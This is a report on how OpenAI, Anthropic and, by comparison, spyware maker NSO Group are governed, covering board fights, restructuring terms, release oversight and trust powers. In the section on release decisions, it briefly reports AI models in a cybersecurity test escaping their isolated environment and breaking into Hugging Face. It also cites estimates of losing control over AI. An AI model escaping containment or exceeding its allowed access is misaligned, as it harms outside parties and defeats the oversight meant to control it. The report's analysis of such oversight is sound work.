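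Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and in 2023 agreed to invest roughly $10 billion more, after ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history. Staff also held stakes that rose with the company's value. The nonprofit still had full legal control, but it governed a business in which thousands of people stood to gain financially from growth.

### How the board dismissed Altman and lost

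In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders used their majority to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him and Brockman from the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever later testified that he had considered such concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

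OpenAI's nonprofit board did not need anyone's permission to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by then, but it had no vote and learned of the decision only minutes before the public. Reuters reported that some investors considered suing, but they would have had a weak case because they had accepted an agreement that put the mission ahead of their returns.

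The pressure on OpenAI's board came from people the company needed. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. But not everyone signed for money. According to a trial report on Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told a court in 2026 that she had signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

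Microsoft made the threat credible by announcing that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit, as Good Morning America reported. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had feared a mass departure from OpenAI and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so staff who moved to Microsoft could have continued much the same work.

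Nobody had the legal power to remove the four directors, and they could have stood by their decision. The New York Times reported that Toner told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff weakened that argument, because the nonprofit would probably have kept control of an almost empty company while its former staff built the same models for shareholders. The directors negotiated instead, and Altman returned as chief executive after four days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed with two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

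The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. After interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the previous board and Altman. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), the directors had not acted over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI's summary said that the directors had acted within their discretion, though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had acted quickly, without warning major partners or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported that the directors also had not realised how much the decision would destabilise the company.

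OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Toner and McCauley repeated what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). Their complaint concerns safety because part-time directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about risks. But nobody was trying to stop a dangerous release that November, and a board that published strong evidence of danger might divide the staff instead of uniting them against the board. The 2023 directors gave almost no public explanation, which made it easier for nearly everyone else to side with Altman.

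### What California and Delaware secured

OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares with no limit on their profits. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, could reduce its contribution to a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI first planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The nonprofit would have become a rich charity that owned shares in the company but had little say in how it was run.

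Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan in October 2024. She hired an investment bank to assess the deal and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 a group of charities, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the group of "serious misconceptions". By the time it replied in May, OpenAI had already dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes that change to the two attorneys general. Both could have gone to court over the deal, and SoftBank's deadline was approaching, so OpenAI had good reason to compromise.

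The October 2025 restructuring abolished the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on returns above the caps in exchange for its 26% stake, which Not For Private Gain (2026) valued at close to $200 billion. The Foundation can spend that money sooner, but if AI makes OpenAI far more valuable than investors now expect, most of the gain will go to other shareholders.

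The table lists the main terms of the two state agreements. The last column is based mostly on a compliance check that Not For Private Gain published in early September 2026. The coalition opposed the restructuring, but it recorded terms that OpenAI had met.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What outsiders knew in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and has the power to remove them | The Foundation still had both powers |
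| Safety and security decisions | Company directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money | The rule is in the company's charter, but OpenAI had not said which decisions it covers |
| Releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it | The committee had formally requested two delays |
| Separate boards | Within a year, the committee's chair and at least one other Foundation director must be off the company's board | Zico Kolter, the chair, was off it, and Paul Christiano's appointment that month added a second |
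| Resources | The company must give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, without charge | Not For Private Gain found no sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| Public reporting | The company must report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | It had not yet published a report, though the first was not overdue |

OpenAI's rule on safety decisions is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance the mission against profit. If releasing a model now would bring in $2 billion but testers wanted another month, directors under the usual duty could weigh the $2 billion against the risk, while OpenAI's directors must ignore the effect on shareholders. They could still argue that OpenAI needs the money to pursue its mission, because it cannot ensure that AI benefits humanity if it falls behind its rivals.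 A court would struggle to tell that argument from an ordinary commercial one.

The Foundation also has to approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of its main assets and almost any new shares with the right to vote for directors. A stock-market listing would therefore not automatically end its control. The Foundation's board could give up control, but only after giving California's attorney general 21 days' notice, during which the state could hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Either side can take a dispute over the agreement to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone.

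Some critics think OpenAI's mission has already been weakened. Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement on OpenAI's latest tax return leaves out the word "safely", which had appeared on every earlier return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed the change. It may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it has little legal effect because the agreement with California defines the mission by the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

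### Who decides whether to release a model

The chief executive still makes the first decision about releasing a model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff test whether a new model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and report the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the model passes a danger threshold, the group also reviews the planned safeguards. It then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding protections. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates makes the final decision for management. His office appoints the group's members and can decide without the group.

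The framework then allows the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee to review decisions and the board to reverse them. In its agreement with California, OpenAI goes further and promises the committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters. OpenAI has not published the contract behind this right, so outsiders do not know whether each major model needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. Altman was a member when Kolter joined the committee in August 2024, according to OpenAI's announcement, and so helped to oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee the following month.

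The best evidence of how the committee behaves is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that its requests for more information before a final review had delayed others, and that nobody at the company had resisted. This suggests that the committee has real power and reviews at least some models before release. But Kolter did not say publicly which models it delayed, for how long or why. Two delays of a few days over missing paperwork would be much weaker evidence of its power than a three-month delay that cost the company much of its revenue.

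A veto over releases also does little to stop a model from causing harm before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but decided they did not need to stop it. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded stronger controls on testing. The public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

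The committee's directors are part-time and depend heavily on what employees are willing to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied breaking the company's rules and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They were defending their own conduct, so their account is only one side of the dispute. But if they are right about the effect on colleagues, the committee could keep all its legal powers and still hear about fewer problems.

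Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. His wording may reflect the question, which was whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. Still, his description fits the Foundation's hiring. It had hired people to lead grants on health and on resilience to AI, but by early September it had no chief executive and no known staff for oversight.

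### Can directors oversee themselves?

By September 2026, nine people sat on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, according to a comment on Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, which brings it to eleven directors. A majority is six, so even if Kolter and Christiano agreed that the company's board had failed, at least four of the other nine would have to vote to replace a board they sit on.

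Shared directors know the business well, and they make it unlikely that the two boards will end up in a public fight that paralyses the company. But at the Foundation they have to judge decisions they may have approved at the company. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI has promised that a majority of the company's directors will be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. California also requires directors with both roles to take annual training in their separate duties, which is a mild remedy.

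The Foundation would have a conflict of interest even if it shared no directors with the company. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation's stake would fall by about $2.6 billion, leaving the Foundation less to spend on medical research and other grants. A harder case is the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious developer that comes close to building human-level AI first. Keeping that promise might destroy much of the Foundation's wealth. No one outside OpenAI knows what preparations it has made to do so.

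Christiano's appointment is the clearest step towards independent oversight since the restructuring. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and the safety committee. In his statement, he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% risk within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

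Christiano will have more influence on the safety committee, where he is one of a few members, than on the full board. His technical knowledge should also make it harder for staff to satisfy the committee with a vague answer. But he admitted softening his writing because he is now a director, and some commenters worried that the public would lose an independent critic. He sensibly asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify from outside, but most of the committee's work is still confidential.

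### What happened when Musk sued

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business for private gain, and that Microsoft had helped them. A nine-person advisory jury heard the case in Oakland in the spring of 2026. After two hours of deliberation, it decided unanimously that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding on 18 May.

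The outcome depended on when the alleged breach happened, so the jury never had to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk had three years to sue over the breach, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. OpenAI argued that this period had started by 2019, when it openly created the profit-making arm, and had therefore ended by 2022. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he could not have known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

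Musk promised to appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because the date was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. The verdict leaves the attorneys general as the main enforcers of the mission. It also suggests that a donor who sees a charity drifting from its mission has to sue early, when evidence of harm may still be limited.

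OpenAI said Musk sued mainly to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI. He could have had that motive and still been right about the law, but a private individual with a rival business is hardly a neutral party to enforce a charity's mission. His lawsuit did force OpenAI's leaders to answer questions under oath. Without it, the public might never have learned that the safety committee had delayed any models.

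### What Danish foundation-owned companies can teach

Foundations have controlled large companies in Denmark for more than a century. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and the Carlsberg Foundation, which supports scientific research, controls the brewer Carlsberg. Each has about three-quarters of the votes in its company but less than a third of the shares, because its shares carry extra votes. Such companies are rare in the United States, partly because a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from holding more than 20% of a business.

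The economist Steen Thomsen has studied foundation-owned companies for three decades. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other companies, which would be surprising if companies needed owners who profit personally from their success. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other owners.

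Some of these differences probably come from which companies end up owned by foundations. A founder is more likely to leave a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, and a strong company would tend to last longer under any owner. Foundation-owned companies also survive longer partly because foundations seldom sell. A healthy company that a competitor buys and absorbs disappears from the register, even though its factories may be doing better than before. The evidence shows that a foundation can own a company for decades without ruining it, but it is weaker on whether the foundation makes the company better.

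None of these measures captures harm to the public. A brewer can borrow little, earn good profits and survive for 150 years while many of its customers drink too much. Foundation control did not prevent misconduct at Novo Nordisk, which the British pharmaceutical industry's trade body suspended for two years in 2023 over its promotion of a weight-loss drug. The Carlsberg Foundation pursues its charitable aims mainly by spending dividends on science. The OpenAI Foundation also makes grants, but its mission depends on how the company builds and releases its product, and the Danish studies did not test whether a foundation can control that.

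In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen measured how separate each Danish foundation was from its company, for example in how many board members they shared, and found that companies more separate from their foundations performed better financially. They suggest that separate foundation directors judge a company more like outside owners and are less attached to its managers. A director without that attachment might also judge safety more independently. The result is a correlation, but it supports California and Delaware's demand for directors who serve only the OpenAI Foundation. The Carlsberg Foundation goes further by having a scientific academy elect all five of its directors from the academy's members.

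Novo Nordisk also shows that a foundation can replace a company's board and make the decision last. The company had lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly, and in October 2025 the foundation demanded faster and wider changes to the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other independent directors left, and in November the foundation used its votes to install its own candidates. The foundation wanted better commercial results, so the company's investors had no reason to unite against it the way OpenAI's investors did in 2023. No competitor was offering to hire the whole workforce either.

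OpenAI's finances also make its position harder than Novo Nordisk's. Novo Nordisk pays for its research and factories largely out of the profits on its medicines, while OpenAI spends more than it earns and has to keep persuading investors to cover the difference. Although the Foundation can choose every director of the company, it cannot make anyone invest, and a long safety delay would reduce OpenAI's income and might deter the investors it needs for the next funding round.

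## What can Anthropic's trust and public benefit status enforce?

Anthropic has no charity above it and relies on its legal status as a public benefit corporation and a trust that elects most of its directors to hold it to its mission. The status lets directors put safety ahead of profit but gives outsiders very little power to make them do so. The trust has more power because it can replace directors, but it cannot stop a release itself. It holds four of the seven board seats, and the founders and employees can together contest one of them. Losing that seat would end the trust's majority.

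### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Delaware law requires the directors to balance this purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects, but it does not rank the three. Directors can therefore legally give up $1 billion of revenue to test a model for longer, and they can usually also legally choose the revenue over the testing.

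A court would therefore look mainly at how the directors reached their decision. They meet the duty if they informed themselves, had no conflicting interest, and made a choice that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Suppose testers warned that a new model could help an attacker disable a hospital's computers, and the directors read the warning, discussed it for an afternoon and approved the release. A shareholder who sued would probably lose. The case would be much stronger if the directors had never read the warning. Even then, the shareholder would be more likely to win a court order than money, because Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness.

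Only shareholders can bring such a case. At a private company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares when they sue. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, 2% of the company was worth nearly $30 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. The listing therefore made it far easier for shareholders to sue over the mission, though it didn't make such suits easier to win. SpaceX, by contrast, has used Texas law to require a 3% stake for suits on the company's behalf.

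People outside the company cannot sue to enforce the balance, even if the directors must weigh their interests. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Without that rule, a company whose purpose names humanity could face a lawsuit from almost anyone, and few people would agree to be directors. Someone harmed by a Claude model could still sue for the injury under ordinary law. But no attorney general supervises a public benefit corporation's mission the way the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's nonprofit.

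The law thus leaves enforcement to investors, many of whom would lose money from a delay. A safety-minded foundation could buy $2 million of shares and sue, but it would face the same lenient test as any other investor. Public benefit status is more useful for protecting Anthropic's directors, because that leniency would also apply if investors sued them for holding back a profitable model.

### How xAI dropped the status

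A company can also give up its public benefit status. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. State records show that xAI had ended the status by May 2024, but the public did not learn of this until CNBC reported it in August 2025. During that time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. Because xAI was private, it did not have to explain the change to anyone but its shareholders.

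Delaware used to require a two-thirds shareholder vote to drop public benefit status, but since 2020 a majority has been enough unless the company's charter requires more. The board must propose the change first. At Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust could refuse to propose it, and the founders could vote it down. But if both groups wanted to end the status, public shareholders would not have enough votes to stop them under the majority rule.

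### Five classes of shares and seven directors

Anthropic's charter divides money and votes among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, capped at 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
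| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%. All of their shares are Class N. If Amazon sold its stake to an unrelated buyer, the shares would become Class A and gain voting rights, but the founders would still have 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

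Before the listing, outside investors filled one of the three board seats that the trust does not fill. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, and common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The founders' share now determines who fills all three seats, so outside investors lost their only guaranteed director when the company went public.

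The trust was entitled to a majority of the board's seats, but it had filled only three of its four, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026 and was still empty in late October. The board was therefore split three to three when the prospectus came out. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

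### If the founders split or leave

Four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders were deadlocked over a board candidate and Class A holders voted 60% to 40% in favour, the Class F votes would split the same way and the candidate would win with 60% overall. Class A holders would therefore decide the outcome, but they include the founders, who own about 240 million Class A shares each. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities.

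Founders can give away up to 98% of their stock without losing their say, according to Lichtenberg. At the offering price, that would reduce a founder's holding from about $20 billion to about $400 million. The Class F share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders remaining in it for 90 days. The founders can also choose to give up the share starting ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report on the prospectus.

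Public shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would keep its four seats. The board would be split into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If the trust later ended, a buyer with most of the shares would normally have to win at two annual meetings to replace a majority of the seven directors. This delay would protect the mission from a hostile takeover, but it would also make bad directors harder to remove.

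### When employees can decide

Employees can be given a vote on only one of the trust's four directors, the "designated" director. When the trust names this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the question to employees. The Class E shares presumably carry this vote.

Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. The trust's power over the board exists to check the founders, but it also makes Anthropic a controlled company, which is exempt from independence rules. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to include her.

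The designated seat matters because the founders elect three directors and the trust can freely choose three, so whoever holds it can decide any vote on which the two sides disagree. Only the trust can nominate someone for the seat, so the founders and employees cannot fill it with their own candidate. But they could block the trust's candidate, or keep a director the trust no longer wants.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

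Anthropic created the trust in 2023, during its third large funding round. The trust was to elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. Under this design, common and preferred shareholders elected the rest. The founders had no special shares that guaranteed them a majority of votes.

The early design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experiment, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The company did not publish the percentages, so outsiders could not tell whether a few large investors could abolish the trust.

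The 2026 charter fixes the trust's share of the board at four out of seven and adds the founders' share and the employee vote. Existing trustees still choose new ones by majority vote, but must tell the board's nominating committee in advance. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

凤凰网 reports that the trust will last until holders of 85% of the ordinary shares vote to end it, or the trust withdraws with the board's approval. The 85% figure comes from coverage of the October filing, which Anthropic replaced with a final prospectus in November, so it is less certain than the seat and vote numbers Zinner takes from the final version. It is also unclear whether shareholders could vote to end the trust while the founders' share exists.

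Public investors who disliked the trust would find an 85% threshold very hard to reach, because holders of slightly more than 15% could block the change by voting against it or not voting. Amazon and Google together own 28% of all the stock, which would be enough to block the change if Class N shares counted. The founders own a little under 10%, but their share would rise to perhaps about 15% if only Class A counted, so they might be able to block it alone.

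Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock would also remove its power. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing allowed this only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders.

The trust agreement, which sets out how trustees must behave and how others can change the trust, was not public on 7 October 2026. A voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed, and that might bind it to choose directors in certain ways, was not public either. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its prospectus later that month, but it is unclear whether they included either document. Press accounts of the trust's powers rely on the description in the prospectus.

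### If the trust wants a release stopped and the founders do not

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in ten days. The trustees want outside experts to test it for two more months, but all seven founders want to release it on schedule.

Before the trustees can act on a problem, they must find out about it. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of most of the company's shares. Selling customers access to a model that stays on Anthropic's computers would not obviously count as a transfer. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic also promised to send test results to the board and the trust before releasing a model that might cross a danger threshold. The board could revise that promise after consulting the trust.

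If the trustees do know, they can advise against the release but cannot forbid it. The prospectus explicitly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Their next step is to persuade the four directors they elected to propose a delay to the board.

A four-to-three vote would settle the matter in the trust's favour. The board could order Dario Amodei to wait, and could dismiss him as chief executive if he refused. The founders could replace the three directors they elect, but not the other four. However, directors must use their own judgement and may not simply vote as the trustees tell them, so the motion would fail if one of the four thought the model was safe enough.

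With one of the trust's board seats empty, as in October, the directors it appoints could at best tie a vote three to three. Executives can normally release a model unless the board stops them, so a tie would favour the founders even if the chief executive had no casting vote.

The trust could then replace directors who had disagreed with it, and could do so freely for three seats. If one of those directors held the designated seat, the nominating committee could object and call the employee vote. Press accounts of the prospectus give no timetable for that vote, and customers could be using the model before employees had finished voting. A new board could still withdraw the model, but it could not undo any harm the model had already caused.

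A lawsuit would be even less useful. The trust's single share has no economic value, so the trust almost certainly could not meet the $2 million minimum for suing to enforce the balancing duty. It would need a friendly shareholder to sue, and a judge willing to act within days in a type of case that directors usually win.

The trust's chance of stopping the release therefore depends on having four directors who already share its concern. The weakest point is the start, when executives decide what counts as ready. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires such a decision to go to the board.

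The trust could also use the same powers to speed up a release. If the trustees thought Anthropic was withholding a useful medical model, they could appoint directors who wanted to release it sooner. Anthropic says the trust's advice covers both the benefits and the risks of advanced AI, so the pace of release is within its remit.

### Does the trust have real power?

The main argument for the trust is that public benefit status has little effect while ordinary shareholders elect the board. Directors may lawfully put safety first, but investors can vote them out for doing it. John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped design the trust, co-wrote this defence, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance published in 2023. Anthropic lets trustees with no financial interest in the company choose a majority of the board, so those directors answer to people who would not lose money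 from a delay.

The argument is sound but incomplete, and the four seats are a power that no group of outsiders has at Meta or SpaceX. The prospectus also defends the founders' share by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted by KSL. That may be true, but almost any founder would write the same. Each founder's stock was worth about $20 billion at the offering price, which gives them a large interest in the company's success even if they keep their pledges to give 80% of it away.

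The AI commentator Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is the right kind of body and thinks it looks like a group for good governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees at the time of the listing were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put the structure under increasing pressure.

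None of the four became known for work on AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the trust's intended fields of expertise. Paul Christiano was one of the five original trustees but left in 2024, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Shah is the only original trustee who remains.

Anthropic could answer that trustees choose directors and do not test models. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security, so he has experience judging other people's technical claims. But if the trustees are generalists, the directors they choose should have the knowledge they lack, and Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan do not have a background in AI safety either. In October, Liddell and Narasimhan were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has spent years bringing drugs through clinical trials,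 which is relevant to deciding when a risky product is ready, but neither member could easily spot a flaw in an AI safety test.

The trustees' independence is also open to question. Frazier pointed out that the founders had helped to select the first trustees, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Earlier trustees choose later ones, which prevents shareholders from packing the trust with their own people and could protect the mission for decades if the founders chose well. But nobody outside can correct a bad choice. According to the 2023 account by Morley and his co-authors, the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can sue if trustees break the trust agreement, but the public cannot.

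Mowshowitz also argues that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. This is true for a single seat, and that seat can decide who controls the board. But the claim is too strong if it means that founders and employees can run the company over the trust's objections, because a trust that already had four loyal directors on the board could outvote the founders without anyone else's approval. The employee vote would matter most when the trust was trying to fill the designated seat or change who held it.

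Employees may be better judges of a model's dangers than the trustees, and some joined Anthropic because of its mission, but they also own stock and work for the founders. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could reverse their board's decision only by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat over any dispute, whatever the charter allows, so the formal vote adds slightly to the power they already had.

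Some critics think such a trust would be dangerous if it had real power. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, identifies only three companies that have ever let guardians of a mission override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections, and years of lawsuits followed.

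People without a financial stake can impose large costs on those who have one, as Unilever's dispute with Ben & Jerry's independent board showed. For AI safety, this is partly desirable, because a trustee who shared in the profits would have a reason to approve a risky release. The dispute also suggests that guardians need to control the company that owns the assets. Ben & Jerry's board could object to the sale, but it did not appoint Unilever's directors. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board of the company that owns the models, so it could block a similar sale if the directors it elected agreed.

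The trustees have not publicly removed a director or forced a delay, so the evidence about their power comes almost entirely from documents. Now that Anthropic is listed, it would have to promptly disclose to the public if the trustees dismissed a director, but it has no similar duty to report when its board ignores the trust's advice.

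## What pressure has worked on privately owned surveillance vendors?

Trade restrictions, heavy debts and lost customers have changed private surveillance companies more than their investors' questions have. NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, has had a series of private owners, and several public pension funds held part of the company through one of them. The funds asked about its human rights record but changed little. An American trade restriction in 2021 hurt NSO far more, yet researchers confirmed that Pegasus had infected the phone of a Serbian university rector in 2026.

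### Why compare spyware with AI?

AI developers have faced serious pressure over safety for only a few years, while NSO has faced pressure over misuse for a decade. NSO's product gives governments secret access to a person's phone, including its messages, camera and microphone. Police can use it to catch murderers, but governments have used it against journalists, lawyers and political opponents. As with advanced AI, the technology is sensitive, the company knows much more than outsiders about how customers use it, and governments are both buyers and regulators.

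NSO differs from the leading AI developers in several ways that limit the comparison. It is far smaller, with revenue of about $250 million in 2018. The AI developers also constantly need new money, which should give their investors more leverage than NSO's had. Researchers can examine a spyware victim's phone, but they have no such evidence for AI accidents that have not happened yet. Critics of spyware also mostly agree that they want fewer sales, while critics of AI companies disagree about the pace of releases.

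### NSO under its first owners

Niv Carmi, Shalev Hulio and Omri Lavie founded NSO in 2010 and named it after their first initials. Control of the company has changed repeatedly since then.

| Period | Who controlled NSO | How they gained control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010–2014 | The founders | Started the company |
| 2014–2019 | Francisco Partners, a Californian private equity firm | Bought 70% for $115 million |
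| 2019–2021 | Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm | Backed a buyout by the founders and managers |
| 2021–2023 | The same Novalpina fund, under a new manager | The fund's investors replaced Novalpina |
| 2023–2025 | Omri Lavie's holding company in Luxembourg | NSO's lenders transferred the shares to it |
| Since 2025 | American investors, reportedly led by the film producer Robert Simonds | Invested tens of millions of dollars |

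While Francisco Partners owned NSO, the main public assurance was NSO's statement that its contracts allowed governments to use Pegasus only against serious crime and terrorism. Francisco Partners later said that its board representatives set strategy and left daily decisions to managers. The firm's strategy was to grow the group, so it added Circles, a phone-surveillance company it bought for $130 million in 2014, and discussed a merger with the Italian spyware maker Hacking Team.

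Outsiders could learn very little about NSO from company records. *Operating from the Shadows* (2021), a joint investigation by Amnesty International, Privacy International and the Dutch research centre SOMO, traced NSO's companies across eight countries and territories. Francisco Partners held its stake through a Cayman Islands company that disclosed almost nothing. A Luxembourg company that sold NSO's products did publish its total sales, which rose from $25 million in 2016 to $169 million in 2018. Part of that rise may have been sales that other NSO companies used to record, since the Luxembourg company was new in 2016. The Luxembourg company refused to list sales by country, saying this would be "seriously prejudicial to the Company".

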